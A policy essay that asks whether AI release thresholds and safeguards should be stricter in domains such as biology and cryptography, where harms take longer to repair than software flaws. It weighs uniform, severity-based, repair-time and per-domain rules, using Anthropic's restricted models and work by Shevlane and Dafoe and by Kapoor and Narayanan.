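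The companies' conditions for widening access are better evidence of what they care about, and those conditions concern safeguards. When Anthropic first withheld a model of this class from the public in April, it made wider access depend on building sufficient protections, Axios reported in June. Glasswing gave defenders time, but finishing their repairs was not the condition for ending the restriction. In November, Anthropic again cited strong safeguards as the reason it can offer Fable to everyone.

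Safeguards are easier to build where a company can tell dangerous requests from harmless ones. In cybersecurity, whether someone has the source code is an imperfect but useful clue. Anthropic has no equally simple clue in biology, where legitimate research and misuse can look alike. This probably explains much of why Anthropic relaxed its rules on finding software flaws but continued to require special access for professional biology.

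Measuring the models' abilities is also harder in biology than in cybersecurity, where a computer can check whether an exploit works. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relies partly on experts' ratings, and it admits that it is hard to be fully confident about whether a model has reached CB-1. It also increasingly doubts that one of its automated biology tests predicts real results, and plans to stop using that test. Anthropic treats models as having CB-1 abilities when it isn't sure, so poor measurement makes its biology rules stricter.

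Chemistry has the weakest evidence of the three. The automated weapons tests in that system card are all biological. Of three chemistry experts who tried Mythos 5.1, two found it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it the lowest score. OpenAI uses biological tests to judge both biology and chemistry. A company that set its rules by repair time would probably treat them separately, because a fast poison leaves almost no time for a remedy but doesn't spread as a virus does. Grouping them is simpler, and it may make sense if the same classifier can cover both.

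Commercial interests probably affected the timing. Anthropic wrote that it wanted to release Fable as soon as it safely could, even with safeguards that were too broad. If most customers had little use for biology, blocking it avoided a delay without losing much business. Mistaken cybersecurity blocks lose more business because they interrupt programmers. Joseph Perla, founder of a company that directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios in September that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interruptions.

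It is hard to tell how much this pressure mattered, since better classifiers would also have led to fewer blocks. But it can't have been the only influence on the rules, because security firms would pay for a model that writes exploits, and Fable 5.2 still refuses to write them for customers Anthropic hasn't vetted.

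## Whether thresholds should be stricter where repair is slower

Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because someone can fix it, but they benefit much less from learning of a danger that nobody knows how to counter. If the same is true of AI models, developers should be more careful with abilities whose harm takes longer to repair. This argument came out of a dispute about an earlier text generator.

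### The argument from computer security

When OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2 in 2019, it called this an experiment in responsible disclosure, a term from computer security. Its critics borrowed from the same field, arguing that attackers would build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study it, and that secrecy doesn't work. Two master's students rebuilt GPT-2 and published their copy to show that withholding it was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that these arguments rely on facts about software that may not hold elsewhere.

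They ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more, and their answer depends on five main factors:

- whether each side would get the knowledge anyway
- whether each side can understand and use it
- how many more people would start working on a defence
- whether an effective defence exists
- how hard it is to get the defence to everyone who needs it.

Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers often find flaws on their own, so keeping flaws secret gives little protection.

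Repair is slower or more difficult in other fields. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed that anyone with an ordinary key to a building could work out its master key. The only complete remedy was to replace the locks, one building at a time, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Nuclear research is the extreme case, since knowing how to enrich uranium doesn't help anyone protect people from a nuclear attack.

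The last two factors on the list cover most of what remediation involves. But Shevlane and Dafoe mainly ask whether a defence is possible and what it costs, and say little about how long it takes. Setting stricter thresholds where remediation is slower extends their argument by placing a vaccine that takes two years between a quick patch and no defence at all. This is reasonable, because people waiting for a vaccine are as exposed as they would be if none were coming.

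Shevlane and Dafoe limit their claim to security. Publication also helps science and the economy, and those benefits can outweigh a loss of security.

### From publishing research to releasing models

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) applies the argument to models that anyone can download. It concludes that publishing such models favours attackers more than publishing ordinary software does, but calls this conclusion tentative because many factors affect the outcome.

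A paper about a flaw gives defenders one thing to fix, but a model can keep finding flaws for as long as people run it. If maintainers already have thousands of flaws waiting, the time it takes to fix one is a poor guide to how long a new one will go unfixed.

Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to make the most difference to people skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A model that explains or carries out each step extends this group to people with much less skill. It helps less skilled defenders in the same way, but a small clinic that can now write a patch still has to test and install it.

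Nobody can take back a paper once people have read it, but a developer can monitor, correct or withdraw a model on its own servers. The argument from publishing therefore applies much better to open weights than to hosted models.

The fourth difference is in what attackers exploit. Shevlane and Dafoe were mostly worried about AI that imitates people, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They expected AI misuse to be harder to counter than software flaws, because nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices. But a model that is good at hacking exploits software flaws, so the lessons of computer security apply fairly directly to it, though they apply badly to a model that helps with biological weapons.

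Overall, the argument supports more caution where repair is slower, but it gives no formula for how much.

### Slow patching and the people it exposes

An obvious objection is that a patch doesn't protect anyone until it is installed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone call the slow ones trailing-edge organisations. These firms use old software, employ few security staff and have so far been safe partly because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled criminal's time. AI removes this protection by reducing the effort an attack takes.

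Murphy and Stone also cite earlier research which found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the attacker gains at low levels of investment and the defender gains at high levels. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed, but a system has a limited number of flaws, and a thorough defender can find nearly all of them. The same AI model could therefore make a company like Google safer while making a small clinic less safe.

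This is a good objection to calling software the domain that is quick to repair, but a weaker one to scaling thresholds by remediation time. Remediation time includes installation, and it is short for browsers but long for hospital pumps. But a developer can't easily offer a model that finds flaws in browsers and not in pumps, so it has to choose one repair time for both. If it uses the slowest, hacking needs stricter rules than biology, since browsers took twelve years to drop SHA-1. If it uses the median, it ignores the people who stay exposed longest.

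A better method is to weight each group's repair time by the harm that group would suffer. This gives heavy weight to owners who patch slowly, because a small share of unpatched systems can account for most of the exposure. Developers can also set separate rules for abilities their classifiers can recognise, such as breaking cryptographic methods.

There is a precedent for a rule that protects owners who are slow to repair harm, even if most people could manage without it. US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits for vulnerable groups in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The precedent is imperfect because withholding a model protects a hospital only until someone else releases a similar one, while a limit on an oil facility protects a school for as long as it applies.

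Withholding a capability can also leave owners who are slow to repair their systems without the tools they need. IDSA's *The Making of a Mythos*, from an Indian defence think tank, criticizes selective access to Anthropic's model for creating an asymmetry, and urges India to update or replace the old systems in its critical infrastructure. In Commey's model, restricting access can delay poorly funded defenders more than the sophisticated attackers it targets, who can get a comparable AI system elsewhere.

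Murphy and Stone report that firms tend to raise security spending only after a successful attack and rarely have to pay for the harm to their customers. A release rule designed around such firms gives them less reason to improve. But patients can't patch a hospital's pumps, so it would be unfair to let them be harmed to teach the hospital a lesson. Making firms liable for the harm, and paying for replacements when firms can't afford them, would address the problem more directly than a stricter threshold.

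*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving early access to "keystone defenders", capable organisations on which many others depend, so that they can find and fix flaws in their software before releasing it. This would help even customers who never install updates, but it would not fix the pumps they already own.

### Severity, spread and counting slowness twice

Shevlane and Dafoe's argument suggests that severity alone shouldn't determine how strict a threshold is, even though a slow repair doesn't matter much if little can go wrong. In their view, a larger potential harm amplifies the security effect of publication, whether that effect is good or bad. A flaw in Facebook matters more than one in a small website, but if Facebook can fix it the same day, its severity is also a reason to find it quickly. A rule based only on severity would restrict the models that are best at finding such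 flaws.

Spread is harder to separate from repair time, because delay does far more damage when a harm spreads by itself. A rule that tightens the threshold by the same amount for each month of repair would therefore be too lenient for a fast epidemic and too strict for computer attacks that don't spread.

A rule can also count slow repair twice. Suppose two threats would each cause $1 billion of damage by the time repair is complete, but one takes ten times as long to repair. The slower threat doesn't need a stricter limit on expected harm, because the $1 billion already includes the damage done during the longer repair.

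Although these two threats have the same expected harm, repair time still affects which safeguard works. A six-month head start might prevent most of the damage from the threat with faster repair but little from the slower one, so the developer would need lasting limits on access for the slower one.

### Estimates that suit whoever makes them

A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find that repair is fast, and it has many figures to choose from. Suppose a rule allows general access if companies patch within 30 days. The model would pass using Qualys's median patch time for 2025, which was nine days, but fail using Verizon's, which was 43.

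Other risk estimates have the same weakness. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that risk limits may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* criticises developers for measuring the risk a model adds against different baselines. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* (2026) gives an example of selective evidence. Anthropic reported that security contractors agreed with 89% of its model's severity ratings, but did not report how often the model flagged correct code as vulnerable.

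The bias can also go towards too much restriction. Commey points out that controlled access protects a company's subscription revenue and its hold over customers, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Publishing weights can attract users and hurt competitors, while other people suffer the harm from any misuse. A company's preference for one or the other is therefore weak evidence for either choice.

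Repair times are easier to check than most other inputs to a risk estimate. Security firms hold billions of patching records, and health agencies know when trials began and how many doses people received. Nobody has similar records of how many people would attack if they could. Including repair times could make the estimate harder to manipulate, if the rule specifies in advance how to measure them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* proposes the useful standard that several evaluators with the same resources should reach the same conclusion.

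Past cases are a less reliable guide to repair time when the pathogen doesn't exist yet. The first COVID-19 vaccine took less than a year, while decades of research have produced none for HIV. A cautious regulator could cite HIV to argue for a strict threshold, and an optimistic developer could cite COVID-19 to argue for a looser one.

### Delayed cures and models with several uses

Strict limits on AI in biology can make repair even slower. If a developer stops its AI from helping with biological research because countermeasures take too long to develop, researchers lose a tool for developing them, so repair stays slow and the rule stays strict. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, warns that overly strict rules could slow biomedical innovation and that weak ones could permit catastrophic misuse.

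Stricter thresholds would probably slow work on vaccines and drugs only a little during an outbreak, when trials and delivery cause most of the delay. They would probably slow it more before an outbreak, when researchers could be preparing those vaccines and drugs.

Trusted access reduces this burden. SecureBio proposes a national standard under which unverified users don't get advanced biological abilities by default, while verified researchers do. Its BioTIER test checks whether a model refuses dangerous requests, even disguised ones, and still answers harmless ones. Some researchers would still not get access, especially those without a well-known institution to vouch for them. Not all of biology needs the same limits, either. The Connected Ideas Project, a newsletter, argues for matching controls to how severe and reversible the harm could be, so that a model for finding targets in rare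 diseases faces fewer restrictions than one that could design a pathogen.

A single threshold for a whole model would restrict all its abilities according to the most dangerous one, even though the same model can write software, answer medical questions and find flaws in a browser. On hosted models, classifiers mostly solve this problem by treating each domain separately, as Anthropic's do.

Separate treatment has its own drawbacks. Saxe argues in *Banning Mythos represents a basic misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity* that limits meant for hacking affect far more than hacking and make it harder for start-ups and independent researchers to build tools for defenders. Users also need to know when a limit applies. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* reports that Fable 5 at first showed users when a weaker model was answering, except in cases of suspected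 distillation. Anthropic apologised after researchers complained, and made the switch visible in those cases too.

A developer who publishes a model's weights can't restrict some domains while opening others, because users can remove the safeguards for any domain. The model therefore has to meet the strictest domain's threshold before publication, unless the developer leaves the dangerous knowledge out of it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites studies in which developers filtered hazardous material out of the training data. The resulting models were far harder to retrain for harm than models with safeguards added afterwards, and did as well on unrelated tasks. A developer could in principle publish such a model for programmers without giving everyone dangerous biological capabilities. But users can still supply the missing information themselves, so filtering is only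 a partial solution.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think this debate puts too much weight on restricting models. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet. In a later essay for the institute, they argue that society should deal with misuse mainly through resilience, its capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

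Like Toner, they think governments could keep an ability scarce only through increasingly intrusive controls. They add that restriction relies on a single barrier, which one cheaper training method could break, and that the damage would then be greater if nobody had prepared. Bernardi and colleagues also argue that controlling the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

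Kapoor and Narayanan take their main example from computer security. Programs that automatically search software for flaws have for years found far more flaws than any person could. Anyone could use them for free, including attackers, and they became standard tools for defenders. For today's models, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for security testing in schools, hospitals and power grids. In biology, they propose better screening of DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials, which would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

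The example supports them where owners can patch what the tools find. It is less reassuring about the thousands of flaws that AI has found but maintainers haven't fixed. Their biological proposals also include restrictions, though on materials instead of models.

Slow repair makes resilience more valuable, since early preparation shortens the response. It also makes a temporary restriction less valuable, because a few months cover only a small part of a repair that takes years. A rule that tightens thresholds as repair time grows would therefore often be strictest where delay alone achieves least. A stricter threshold makes sense in those domains only if it leads to lasting safeguards or if the developer uses the delay for enough preparation to justify it.

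Kapoor and Narayanan concede that restricting access might help in the short run and that testing before release could give defenders time. They also admit that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. This is a serious problem for their position, because a developer that releases a model today has to consider hospitals as they are now, without the improvements a better government would have funded. The Centre for Future Generations writes that preparation must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of models.

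Other experts have moved towards doing both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a fourth pillar of its research agenda as gaps in prevention became clearer. Bengio and colleagues expect safeguards to fail sometimes, and a prepared society will suffer less when they do.

### Harms that justify restriction at any repair speed

Kapoor and Narayanan's essay replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who thinks AI may justify extraordinary rules against selling products that are too dangerous, partly because new abilities can surprise even the developers. If nobody foresees a threat, nobody can estimate how long the harm will take to repair, so a rule that depends on repair time can't be applied to it.

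A second argument applies to threats that people do foresee. Suppose society accepts at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of a disaster it could not recover from. Even if faster repair cuts the chance from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, the risk is still a hundred times too high. Other industries use limits of this kind. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* notes that US aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent a safe landing at most once in a billion flight hours.

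The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes society's resilience into account, but it also sets red lines that mark unacceptable outcomes. A developer must suspend the release of a model that crosses one.

Fixed limits can also block useful research long after society has learned to deal with the danger, and people disagree about where they belong. They are easiest to defend for harms that could kill very many people or destroy the institutions that would repair the damage. Even then, better countermeasures should prompt a new estimate of the risk but not change how much risk is acceptable.

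### Four rules applied to the same cases

Suppose tests show that a model helps someone with basic training do four things that previously required an expert: attack browsers, break cryptography, spread a pathogen and carry out a local chemical attack. What would each rule require before general release?

The uniform rule uses the same threshold and safeguards in every domain. The severity rule is stricter the worse a plausible attack could be. The remediation rule is stricter the longer repair takes. The last rule also uses one threshold for all domains, here expert-level help for a novice, but fits the safeguards to each one.

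| Case | Uniform | Severity | Remediation time | Common threshold, safeguards by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser flaw | Strict | Lenient for most flaws, strict for one that could affect billions of people | Lenient, because updates take days or weeks | Browser makers get access first, then everyone does, with monitoring |
| Cryptography | Strict | Very strict | Strictest, because migration takes years | Vetted researchers only, and attack methods stay secret while owners migrate |
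| Spreading pathogen | Strict | Strictest | Very strict, because wide vaccination took about two years for COVID-19 | Vetted researchers only, with no planned end |
| Local chemical attack | Strict | Moderate | Lenient or strictest, depending on what counts as repair | Refusals for unverified users, while governments secure chemicals and place antidotes |

The uniform rule is simple and hard to manipulate, but it applies the same threshold to browser flaws and pathogens. A threshold strict enough for pathogens keeps useful tools from programmers, while one lenient enough for browser flaws is dangerous in biology.

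Basing thresholds on severity can give different results from basing them on repair time. The damage from breaking a common cryptographic method could take longer to repair than the damage from an epidemic, but an epidemic can kill millions of people, so most people would want the stricter rule for the pathogen. The results also differ for a browser flaw that could affect billions of people. A rule based on severity would restrict the model, although the browser maker could fix the flaw within days if it had access.

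The remediation rule does worst in the chemical case. If repair means treating victims with existing antidotes, the rule is lenient because treatment is over within hours, but it is over that quickly because most of the harm has already happened. The rule becomes extremely strict if repair means developing a new antidote, which can take a decade. Neither definition reflects what would help, which is mainly preventing the attack and having antidotes nearby.

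The fourth rule handles the chemical case best because it takes into account which measures work in each domain. It also avoids scaling the threshold itself. Nobody has a common scale for biological and hacking ability, so it is unclear what it would mean for a threshold to be "twice as strict" for biology as for hacking. Developers can at least try to compare how much harm their safeguards stop. Landolt and colleagues support this approach for cybersecurity, where they find that the order in which people get access matters more than the deployment threshold.

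A rule that lets developers choose different safeguards for each domain also lets them choose weak ones and call them suitable, so it needs fixed requirements. Severity can determine how much of the harm the safeguards must stop, and repair time can determine whether a head start for defenders is enough or access must stay limited. A separate cap can cover the worst outcomes. Safeguards for individual domains mostly don't last once a model's weights are open, so for open-weight models the rule is in effect the strictest case in the table.

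*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends a similar approach. Companies would decide how much risk is acceptable, use that to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds because they are easier to test. Repair time would affect the capability thresholds through the risk estimate, even if the final rule doesn't include it.

### Evidence and reasons for review

Commey calls a capability threshold an "incomplete rule" because two equally capable models can warrant different decisions if defenders are faster in one case. A decision-maker needs at least five kinds of evidence to apply any rule that accounts for defenders' speed.

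| Evidence | Who should supply it |
|---|---|
| What the model adds to existing tools, with safeguards and without them | Independent evaluators with full access to the model |
| How long repair takes for each group of systems or people, including those it never reaches | Cybersecurity and health agencies, using records from security firms, hospitals and trials |
| How soon attackers and defenders could each get a similar ability elsewhere | Government testing institutes and independent research groups |
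| How much legitimate work the safeguards block | Developers, checked against reports from the users they turned away |
| How much harm is acceptable | Legislators and regulators |

Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured well, including the time between getting a model and having working protection, and how often safeguards block legitimate defensive work. Until someone measures them well, decision-makers should estimate a range for each and check whether their decision changes within it.

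The developer should not be the only source of evidence. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic was effectively deciding who got one of the most advanced hacking tools ever built, and that some experts would have given it to every defender. According to SecureBio, companies give outside evaluators different levels of access and often decide what those evaluators may test. SecureBio wants the US government to require independent biological tests for any model it buys or uses, and to protect developers from some liability if they submit to testing and fix the problems found. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants independent assessment before release to replace voluntary oversight by developers. The Belfer Center proposes licensing private auditors to enforce safety outcomes set by the government. Auditors could work faster than a new agency, but they would have a reason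 to be lenient if developers could choose among them.

No test can settle how much harm is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes regulators as the most legitimate body to decide. They would have to weigh harms against benefits, decide how much safety measures may cost, and choose how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. SecureBio adds that governments still need to decide who may declare that a model has crossed a threshold. Settling this before the next emergency would help, since in June the US government reportedly gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5.

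A decision should also state in advance what would reopen it. Commey suggests four triggers: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and defenders' failure to deploy the protection they promised. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also lists changes to the model itself as triggers, such as new training methods, new tools or a different form of release. It recommends regular reviews of the total risk, because several releases that each add a small risk can together create a large one.

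Changes in repair time should also be on the list, whether repair becomes faster or slower. A licensed vaccine with enough doses in storage, or a finished migration to new cryptography, would be a reason to relax limits on the relevant capabilities. A weakness in the new cryptographic standards, or the cancellation of a major vaccine programme, would be a reason to tighten them. A developer can't tighten limits on open weights after publishing them, so it should use the more pessimistic repair times when deciding whether to publish.
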